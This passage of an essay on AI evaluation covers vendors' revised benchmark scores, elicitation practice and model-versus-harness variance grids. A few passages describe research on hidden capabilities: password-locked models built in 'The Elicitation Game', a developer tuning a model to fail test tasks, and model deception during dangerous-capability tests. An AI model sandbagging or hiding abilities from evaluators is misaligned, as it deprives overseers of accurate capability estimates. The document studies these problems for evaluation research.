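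Marie points out that companies often run their newest model themselves with the latest harness but copy older or third-party scores for its competitors, so results for the same model can differ greatly. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of office workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. So large a gap probably comes from differences in the benchmark version, the harness or the scoring.

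The Astra launch also showed how quickly such figures can change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Fortune), compared archived copies of OpenAI's post from 3 September with the version online the next day. OpenAI had withdrawn the post and put it back with different numbers. It told Fortune that it couldn't disclose why it withdrew the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

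The last column below comes from a later version of the post. Lower hallucination rates are better. The ExploitBench row refers to OpenAI's internal set of recent vulnerabilities.

| Published figure | First version | That evening | Next day | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
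| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

Stanford AI researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly and that better scores help its marketing. People in the industry call this "benchmaxxing". Reuel and Hardy also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, for giving almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

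Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, said he wasn't surprised that the scores changed, because the exact model version, its settings, the harness and the grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users.

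The table fits Chen's explanation better. All five figures ended where they had started, which would be odd if the changes were meant to inflate them. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score also made Astra's improvement look smaller, and OpenAI raised two Anthropic scores on HealthBench Professional. Still, people who read the post that first evening saw a bigger lead for Astra in mathematics than the later version supports.

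Reuel and Hardy's complaint about documentation holds whatever OpenAI's motives were. The change from 4.2% to 2% on the hallucination test would come from 11 answers if the test had 500 questions, and from 110 if it had 5,000. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for a difference of 110. Readers can't judge the revision without knowing roughly how many questions the test had.

The ExploitBench figure shows how hard it can be to tell what customers get. OpenAI told Fortune that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level the company didn't sell, which would be a reason to use the 5.5% figure instead. In a later footnote, OpenAI said that the 5.5% resulted from the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers wouldn't face, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. If both statements are right, neither number exactly describes the product.

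Forlini also reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. These are close to ARC Prize's Provider Adapter results at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the maximum-effort score with the best one, as its rule for the table allows.

### What independent product tests add

An outside tester can at least choose the configuration instead of leaving that choice to the vendor. The Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks that cover changes to real software projects, command-line work and questions about codebases. Its current version, 2.1, has 322 tasks and gives each agent three attempts at each task.

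In early September, under version 1.4, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70, according to TNW. Astra scored 67 in Codex, and OpenAI's launch table lists Sol at 65.1. That two-point gain is small, given that Astra did much better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even in a plain harness. Testing the whole system instead of the model probably doesn't explain the contrast, because Astra also gained almost nothing on Artificial Analysis's index of models, where it scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. The kind of task seems to matter more.

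These scores aren't comparable with results under version 2.1. The index has had eight versions since May 2026. Since version 1.4, Artificial Analysis has replaced one of the index's three benchmarks and updated the other two. The results page, *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, advises readers to compare scores only within the current set of benchmarks. Frequent updates keep a test difficult but make it hard to tell whether a product has improved over a year.

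The firm's index of models now runs Terminal-Bench in a minimal harness, while its coding index tests "model and harness pairs", according to a post by the firm that The Code reproduces. Version 5 of the model index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Astra followed with 57.

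The model index covers many kinds of work but doesn't test the products people use for it. The coding index does test products, but only on software, so a good score supports a claim only about programming. We would need similar tests of products in many other fields before we could call one generally capable.

An outside tester may also be unable to see everything inside the product. SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard, suggests that Claude Code's position relative to Claude Opus 4.5 was partly due to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, handling some of the agent's actions. This is only a hypothesis, but a product could easily contain several models under one name. A researcher would then be wrong to credit the whole score to Opus, although customers may not mind.

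OpenAI says that Astra and an updated Codex harness together complete tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as Sol did in the existing product. A customer who upgrades can use that figure as it stands. A researcher who wants to know how much of the speed comes from Astra would also have to run Astra in the old harness and Sol in the new one. Artificial Analysis has tried to isolate the harness's effect by running the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode.

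## The case for testing the strongest system that could be built around a model

A product test measures only what one company has built around its model, sometimes with safeguards that lower the score. Once the model is available, other people can write better prompts, connect new tools or build another harness. Many safety testers therefore do what they call *elicitation*, which means trying to find out what a model could do in the best system someone could reasonably build around it.

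The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes such experiments as attempts to unlock or enhance a trained model's latent abilities. A tester might prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, or generate several answers and pick the best. Building a harness also counts as elicitation, as does having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

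METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines not to test a model just as it comes. Someone could steal or download the weights and train the model further. Even if the weights stay secret, a popular model will have many users trying different prompts and tools. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a test while leaving most of its underlying ability intact, which is harder to hide if the tester is trying to raise the score.

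The quantity these testers want can be written down, though nobody can measure it exactly. Let $f(m,e)$ be the score of model $m$ with enhancements $e$, which can include a harness, tools and a little extra training. If $E_B$ is the set of enhancements that a team could build with budget $B$, the attainable score is

$$A_B(m)=\max_{e\in E_B} f(m,e).$$

The *elicitation gap* is $A_B(m)-f(m,e_0)$, where $e_0$ is the setup the tester used. The tester knows $f(m,e_0)$ to within some random error, but would have to try every setup in $E_B$ to know $A_B(m)$.

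### What a failure leaves open

If one setup scores well, the attainable score is at least that high, but even after ten setups fail, an eleventh might still work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 once OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory.

However, a success proves something only about the whole system, and a tool in that system may have done the skilled part. The model might also have made a lucky guess or memorised the answer. METR's guidelines treat scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated attempts at a ten-point task as a warning sign. But they also recommend collecting specific evidence of memorisation before discarding a high score, which makes sense if missing a real ability is the greater danger.

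A failure isn't worthless either. How much it shows depends on how good the tester's methods are. Suppose the tester starts with a probability $P$ that some affordable setup would let the model do a task, and the team's methods would find such a setup with probability $q$ if it exists. After the team fails, the probability becomes

$$\frac{P(1-q)}{1-Pq}.$$

With $P$ at 50% and $q$ at 90%, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. With $q$ at 30%, a failure lowers it only to 41%, so the tester has learned little.

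Nobody knows $q$ for a real model, but researchers can estimate it for models built for the purpose. In *The Elicitation Game*, they train language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test how well various techniques bring it out. Because they put the ability there, they know when a technique has missed it. The paper also notes that people have found hidden abilities in ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

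### Three kinds of failure

A tester who wants to close the gap has to decide which failures to fix. METR's guidelines divide them by cause.

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that works almost everywhere. For example, a bug in the harness might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might submit an answer unchecked with most of its token budget left.
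- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, or fail to use information from earlier in its context.
- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix for one set of tasks that may cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step might run out of tokens on long tasks, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on short ones.

The tester works on all three kinds of failure using a small set of practice tasks, the *dev set*, and then runs a separate *test set*. On the test set, the tester may still repair spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but must leave real failures alone. METR allows either treatment for trade-offs. The separate test set guards against a harness that works only because engineers tuned it to tasks they had already seen.

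METR described these guidelines as reasoned guesses. When it published them, it hadn't run a full evaluation using this method or checked that the categories correspond to real differences between failures.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, so it is hard to say how much elicitation adds in general. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

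The gain is $C'/C$, where $C$ is the compute used to train a model that is tested with the enhancement, and $C'$ is an estimate of the training compute a plain model would need to reach the same score. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often had only a lower limit. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's.

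Their example of chain-of-thought prompting uses PaLM, a Google model from 2022 that came in several sizes. The middle version had 62 billion parameters (weights) and the largest had 540 billion. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so the compute was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. On two sets of maths word problems, prompts with worked reasoning improved the 62-billion version by more than the step up to 540 billion did. The gain was therefore at least

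$$\frac{540}{62}\approx 8.7,$$

which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. They think this is too high, because the largest PaLM had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder to beat. When they repeated the calculation with data from more recent models, they got smaller gains. The prompting wasn't free, either, since the written reasoning made answers up to ten times as long.

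Most of the enhancements reviewed had gains above 5, and some were above 20, but many helped only with certain tasks. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20 on facts and maths. It showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

The unit can also produce absurd numbers. Suppose the plain model's score rises by $\beta$ points for every tenfold increase in compute. An enhancement that adds $\Delta$ points then has a gain of $10^{\Delta/\beta}$, so a 20-point improvement is a gain of 10 if $\beta$ is 20, but 10,000 if $\beta$ is 5. A huge gain may only mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. For one combination of fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and majority voting on maths problems, the calculation gave 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues suspected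 that the assumed straight-line relationship was wrong.

The unit doesn't work for most harnesses. A model with no harness can't run code or browse the web however much compute went into its training, so $C'$ doesn't exist. This seriously limits the method's use for measuring how much a harness contributes, and Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one harness with another instead. The limitation is easy to overlook when people quote the main figures. UK AISI, for instance, writes that research puts the benefit of elicitation at five to twenty times the training compute. Eli and Joel tried to predict future gains in the same unit in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork.

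METR (2024) took the more direct route, testing GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With the same simple harness, the success rate was 5% for the raw network and 30% for the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had more training in following instructions and using tools. METR then built a much more elaborate harness, which had extra tools and generated eight possible actions at each step for a separately trained model to choose from. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Two popular open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

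So in that experiment OpenAI's training added about three times as much as METR's engineering. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and METR could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's restricted interface. The simple harness also worked reasonably well on those tasks, whereas the plain harness for ARC-AGI-3 held Sol and Astra back much more.

### METR's own harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR chooses the harness. METR tries the model on a small dev set, picks from options such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Afterwards, it looks for cheating and checks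 whether the agent had enough tokens.

METR chooses a suitable harness for each model from a short list instead of locking every model into the same one. It reasons that a comparison is more informative if neither model is held back by its software. Readers who distrust the results usually suspect that the harnesses on the list are too weak, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their commercial coding harnesses than METR has into its own.

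METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this suspicion on two models. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had measured GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. A METR researcher reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

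To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researcher used a *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples at random from the existing results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5%, but Triframe's apparent lead isn't statistically significant.

Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so the researcher repeated the Opus run with a budget of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. A different model, GPT-5-Codex, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. (A factor of two would still be a large effect in most other tests.)

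The transcripts suggest that the commercial harnesses were partly unsuited to the test. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered to do further work for a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's guidelines list false assumptions about a human helper as a spurious failure that testers should fix. The researcher thought small changes, such as prompts telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve them. The experiment therefore compares METR's harnesses with lightly adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex, and doesn't show how good either commercial harness could become with more work.

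METR's result is still useful evidence that a famous product isn't necessarily the strongest system. But GPT-5.5 scored better on Terminal-Bench in Codex, which suggests that the strongest system may vary by model and task. METR's result also may not apply to the newest models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the benefit of a harness that greatly helped the strongest models might not show up clearly.

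### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts it on the market. Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface. Under Recital 100, a system that contains a general-purpose model is a general-purpose AI system if integrating the model makes the system capable of serving a variety of purposes.

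The EU AI Act allows a general model inside a narrow system, such as a chatbot that only answers questions about train tickets. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some kind of interface.

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Providers can meet this duty by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Regulators presume that providers who follow the Code comply with the Act.

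According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The examples include harnesses, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and the amount of computation the model can use on each task. So although the legal duty concerns the model, a company has to build systems around it to evaluate it.

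The Code also requires elicitation to match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the provider expects people to use it. These could require quite different tests, and a single score is unlikely to describe both. A well-funded attacker might write a special harness and run it thousands of times, while an ordinary customer uses the default product.

There is less detail about how much effort is enough. The Future of Life Institute notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per task in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies can also allow for harnesses that nobody has built yet by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 policy did this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded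 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. An example safety framework from METR (2025), based partly on the Code, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and a safety margin.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a draft guide on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guide's practices as voluntary and presents Princeton researchers' own findings on how reliably agents perform.

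A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a more careful statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely. This is valuable, but the usual error bars cover only sources of uncertainty such as the choice of questions and random variation between runs. They don't cover the choice of harness, so a model that scores 40%, plus or minus 2 points, could score 70% in a harness that nobody has tried.

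General testing guides also tend not to cover harnesses. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document available from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent tests because harness design, sandbox settings and reliability raise problems of their own. It refers readers to other documents for these, including the NIST guide and METR's protocol.

### When to stop

The attainable score $A_B(m)$ never falls as the budget grows, so "the strongest system" has no definite meaning until someone sets a limit. Under METR's stopping rule, testers fix every spurious failure, then continue until they have dealt with all the major causes of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR's (2024) example protocol aims for tests that a small team could complete with a few million dollars. These are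 sensible working rules, but a team that chose a different limit could get a different result.

Both spending and engineering effort need limits. With enough preparation, engineers can put the solutions into the harness, as ARC Prize did with its program that replays human moves, and the model then contributes nothing. The limit on effort has to cover the kind of help allowed as well as the amount.

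The answer also depends on how much the system may spend each time it runs. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker who can see whether an attack worked may care about the 63%, but a law firm that needs one good draft and can't easily tell which of 100 is good should care about the 1%. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, therefore recommends allowing many attempts where they are relevant to the threat.

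Extra attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Davidson and colleagues cite results from AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, although the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute.

UK AISI sets the budget for building the system by considering particular kinds of attacker, who differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. This works well for assessing risk. General capability has no obvious attacker on which to base the budget, so a tester would do better to report scores at several budgets than to treat one score as the model's true ability.

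### A separate harness for every task

Even with a fixed budget, an upper limit for risk is a poor measure of generality. Someone planning a cyberattack needs a system that is good at cyberattacks, and doesn't care if it fails at everything else. A safety tester can therefore look for the best harness separately for each dangerous task. If we averaged the results, we would get the left side of this inequality:

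$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_h f_i(m,h)\ \ge\ \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(m,h).$$

Here $f_i(m,h)$ is the score on task $i$. The right side is the average for the best single harness. Suppose one harness scores 90% on programming and 10% on historical research, and another does the reverse. Choosing the better harness for each task gives an average of 90%, but either harness alone averages only 50%.

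When the tester chooses the harness for each task, the score includes the tester's judgement about what the task requires, and each harness might fail on tasks its designers never considered. Using different harnesses would be comparable to a person choosing different tools for different jobs if the system made the choice itself. A program that reliably picked the right harness for an unfamiliar task would be part of a single system with a score of 90%.

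METR's time horizons avoid much of this problem because METR uses the dev set to select a harness from a short list before running the larger test. This brings them closer to the right side of the inequality. But the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they show little about how well the same agent would handle other kinds of work.

Some advice that is good for testing risk is bad for testing generality. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that companies train a model further on tasks similar to those in the test. An attacker with the weights might do the same, so the higher score is relevant to risk. But by Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation, the extra training makes the score much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

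One of METR's examples of a trade-off is a browsing tool that can't read certain websites without special code for each one. An evaluator may write that code during the test, which is reasonable if an attacker could write it too. But if an engineer has to write code for every such website, the agent's score partly reflects how many of them the engineer has already seen.

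## Separating the model's share of a score from the harness's share

When the tester chooses the harness, the score depends partly on that choice. One solution is to treat each score as a result for a particular model in a particular harness, rather than as a fact about the model. Zhang and colleagues defend this view for *long-horizon* tasks, in which an agent needs many steps of tool use and has to recover from its own errors. They also make a bolder claim, the Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that among models of similar ability, changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as changing the model.

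We can accept that a score belongs to a model and harness together without accepting the thesis, because a harness could contribute to every score and still make little difference to any comparison. That difference has to be measured, and it varies greatly with the task, models and harnesses tested.

### Locked and factorial designs

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. The tester can run every model in one locked harness, which gives a fair ranking for that harness but no information about others. Or the tester can use a *factorial design*, running each of several models in each of several harnesses to see whether the ranking changes. The smallest version uses two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and grading throughout.

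Testers disagree about what else to hold fixed. Zhang and colleagues would also use the same stopping rules in every test, which makes it easier to tell what caused a difference in scores. Wang and colleagues run each harness as its developers released it, with its own prompts, retries and stopping rules. This makes their results harder to trace to one feature, but the results apply to software that people can install.

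The main drawback of a factorial design is its cost, which grows with the number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their nine-pair grid at $216. Nine single runs on ARC-AGI-3 would cost around $200,000 at the rate ARC Prize paid to test Astra at maximum effort.

In return, the tester can divide the variation in scores into parts. Write the score of model $M$ in harness $H$ as

$$B(M,H)=\mu+\alpha_M+\beta_H+\gamma_{MH}.$$

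Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\alpha_M$ is how far the model's own average lies above $\mu$, and $\beta_H$ is the same for the harness. What remains is the *interaction* $\gamma_{MH}$, which is positive when a model does better in a harness than their two averages would predict. In a complete grid, the variances add up exactly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B)=\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)+\mathrm{Var}(\beta)+\mathrm{Var}(\gamma).$$

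### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes real bugs in open-source software. They built three harnesses. The minimal one sends the model the whole history every time and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones and retries after failures. The full one also checks the agent's work at each step and can return to an earlier state. Each model-harness pair attempted every task twice, with at most 50 steps per attempt. The table gives the average percentage solved.

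| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.17 |
| Average | 53.17 | 58.00 | 63.17 | 58.11 |

The model part is the variance of the three row averages around 58.11:

$$\frac{0.06^2+0.89^2+(-0.94)^2}{3}\approx 0.56.$$

The harness part uses the column averages in the same way:

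$$\frac{(-4.94)^2+(-0.11)^2+5.06^2}{3}\approx 16.67.$$

To measure the interaction, we compare each score with the model's average plus the harness's average minus the overall average. GLM-5.1 in the full harness would score $58.17+63.17-58.11\approx 63.2$ on that basis, but it scored 65.5, so its interaction is about 2.3 points. The average of the nine squared interactions is 1.81. The total variance is therefore 19.04 squared percentage points, of which the model accounts for 3%, the harness for 88% and the interaction for 9%.

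Zhang and colleagues report a different summary. They take the variance of each model's three scores and average the results, which gives 18.48. They then take the variance of the three scores in each harness, and those average 2.37. The ratio of the two averages is 7.80. But both averages include the interaction:

$$18.48=16.67+1.81,\qquad 2.37=0.56+1.81.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that this happens in every complete grid. The ratio of 7.80 therefore understates how large the harness's own part is relative to the model's own part. Comparing those two parts directly would give about 30. The ratio still correctly shows which part is larger, since adding the same amount to both can't change that.

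Two patterns in the logs may explain why results differed between the harnesses. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. The full harness caught patches that fixed the target bug but broke something else.

### How much could be chance

The harness effect in this grid looks real, but the differences between models may be noise. If we guess that two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$ points with one run each, and at best 3.2 points with two. Within each harness, eight of the nine gaps between models are 3 points or less, and the largest is 5.

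The same noise affects the variance parts. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single score, a gap between two scores has variance $2\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2$ lies between about 5 and 10. Even if all the models and harnesses were equally good, noise in a three-by-three grid would on average produce a model part of $2\sigma^2/9$, a harness part of the same size and an interaction part of $4\sigma^2/9$.

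| | Expected from noise alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.1 to 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Harness | 1.1 to 2.2 | 16.67 |
| Interaction | 2.2 to 4.4 | 1.81 |

Only the harness part exceeds what noise would produce. So the grid is good evidence that these three harnesses differ, but it gives no reason to think the models differ or that some models suit some harnesses better.

Zhang and colleagues claim evidence of interaction because they count six *ranking reversals* in nine comparisons. A reversal means that one model beats another in one harness and loses to it in a second. GPT-5.4 leads in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. But six is the most reversals possible with three models and three harnesses. Each pair of models either keeps the same order in all three harnesses or has a different order in one of them, which counts as two reversals because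 that harness differs from both of the others. If the models were equally good and each harness's ranking were random, all six reversals would still appear about 47% of the time.

Three of the six also depend on a gap of half a point, which is one extra task solved in one of the two runs. In the first run alone, two of the comparisons are ties and only three reversals remain.

The two runs also agree surprisingly well, with no pair's total changing by more than one task. If each pair had ten tasks with a fifty-fifty outcome, agreement that close in all nine pairs would happen about once in 500 tries. In *When Agents Fail*, by comparison, the model MiniMax M3 solved 82% of 45 similar tasks at least once in four attempts but averaged 63%, so it must have solved at least a quarter of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Zhang and colleagues describe their runs in one place as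 "selected final artifacts". If they chose among several runs, the true variation between runs could be larger than in the published scores.

### The ratio depends on who is in the grid

Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they had nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, from 44.6 to 45.4, so the model part was almost certain to be small. If we replaced Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points lower in every harness, the harness part and the interaction would stay the same, but the model part would rise from 0.56 to about 102, and the ratio would fall from 7.80 to 0.18.

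The choice of harnesses matters too. The minimal harness is deliberately bare, and without it the ratio drops to 3.3.

The thesis applies only to models of comparable ability, so adding a weak model wouldn't refute it. But this restriction also makes the thesis less surprising, because if we select models with close scores, we should expect the harness to explain most of the remaining variation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have only an informal test of comparability, based on leaderboard scores that harnesses also affect. The result is still useful to someone choosing between the top few models, who may gain more from a better harness than from switching models.

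A model has no fixed share of a benchmark score, just as a trait has no single heritability. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that comes from genes, and it depends on how varied the environment is in the population biologists study.

### What larger grids show

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger grid on medical tasks, with five open-weight models in five harnesses. Each pair attempted 107 tasks three times. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and variation between runs for 18%. With all five models, the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use was below 1 for every kind of task, ranging from 0.18 for clinical calculations to 0.64 for finding facts in long patient histories. With only three of the models, the ratio for patient histories rose to 1.45.

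No harness was best for every model and task. Most leads were small, and the leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

*When Agents Fail* helps to show how much the task matters, because it tests the same four models in the same four harnesses on several benchmarks, with four attempts per task. Splitting its average scores as above gives these shares, which include some random variation:

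| Benchmark | Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Customer services over many turns | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Fixing bugs | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning over long contexts | 9% | 67% | 23% |

Testing on only one benchmark can be misleading, because VitaBench results alone would suggest that the harness hardly matters, and LOCA-Bench results alone would suggest the same about the model. On LOCA-Bench, all four models did best in the Codex harness. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in another harness, Pi. LOCA-Bench strains an agent's memory, so context management could explain the difference, but these scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

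A single unsuitable harness can also change the answer. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* tests four small models in five harnesses on 18 tasks. Its main scores give 30% of the variance to the model and 54% to the harness. Without mini-swe-agent, whose reply format had defeated the smallest models, the shares become 45% and 41%. (The study comes from the developers of Mingbird, the harness that scored highest.)

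It isn't clear whether harnesses will matter less as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* describes several studies that disagree. One ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and found that changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points. The most capable model gained the most on the harder tasks, although the researcher had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the harness. Another study, of ten models, found that as models became more capable, the harness's benefit shrank on bug fixes and grew on more open-ended programming.

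### Large harness effects can leave rankings intact

Zhang and colleagues also collect results from public leaderboards. Their largest differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has tested models in more than one harness. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent harness and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's score fell by nearly 48 points.

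These effects are huge, but Sonnet and GPT-5 each lost 34 points. Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses, so either one would have given the same ranking. Rankings change only when the interaction between model and harness is large compared with the gaps between models, and a high ratio of harness variance to model variance doesn't show how large that interaction is.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other in one shared harness, according to figures Zhang and colleagues take from the company Morph. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gain is nearly twice the range among the models, but the range covers only leading models, which were already close together, and the gain comes from one model in its own developer's product.

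The same source reports that adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of interaction between model and tool. Yet they also report that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points for every model. Adding it to both models could change their order only if their original scores were within about 0.1 points of each other. More likely, only one of the two models had the tool in that comparison, which would show that the tool helps but not that it helps some models more than others.

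They also cite Epoch AI's December 2025 article *Why Benchmarking Is Hard*, which found that changing the harness shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures are maximums, so typical differences were presumably smaller. Epoch recommends using a locked harness, mini-SWE-agent, to compare models.

Other grids contain more convincing changes of rank. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 30.6 points on SWE-bench-45 in the OpenCode harness and lost to it by 5.6 in Codex. With 45 tasks, DeepSeek's small lead could be luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the 36-point swing between harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek led in all four harnesses, while MiniMax came last in one and second in two others. A tester who locked the harness there would have identified the best model with any of the four, but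 could have misjudged how the other models ranked.

Stable rankings might help explain why benchmarks have been useful despite their faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who studies where benchmarks went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway. If models usually kept the same order when test conditions changed, researchers could use scores to learn which methods work, even if the scores meant little in themselves. The agent grids support this only for large gaps between models. They give less reason to trust the order of models a few points apart, and new leaderboard results often involve gaps that small.

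A complete grid isn't the only way to separate the two contributions. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Ge and others that estimates separate abilities for models and harnesses with *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ in harness $h$ solves task $i$ is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\phi_h-b_i)}},$$

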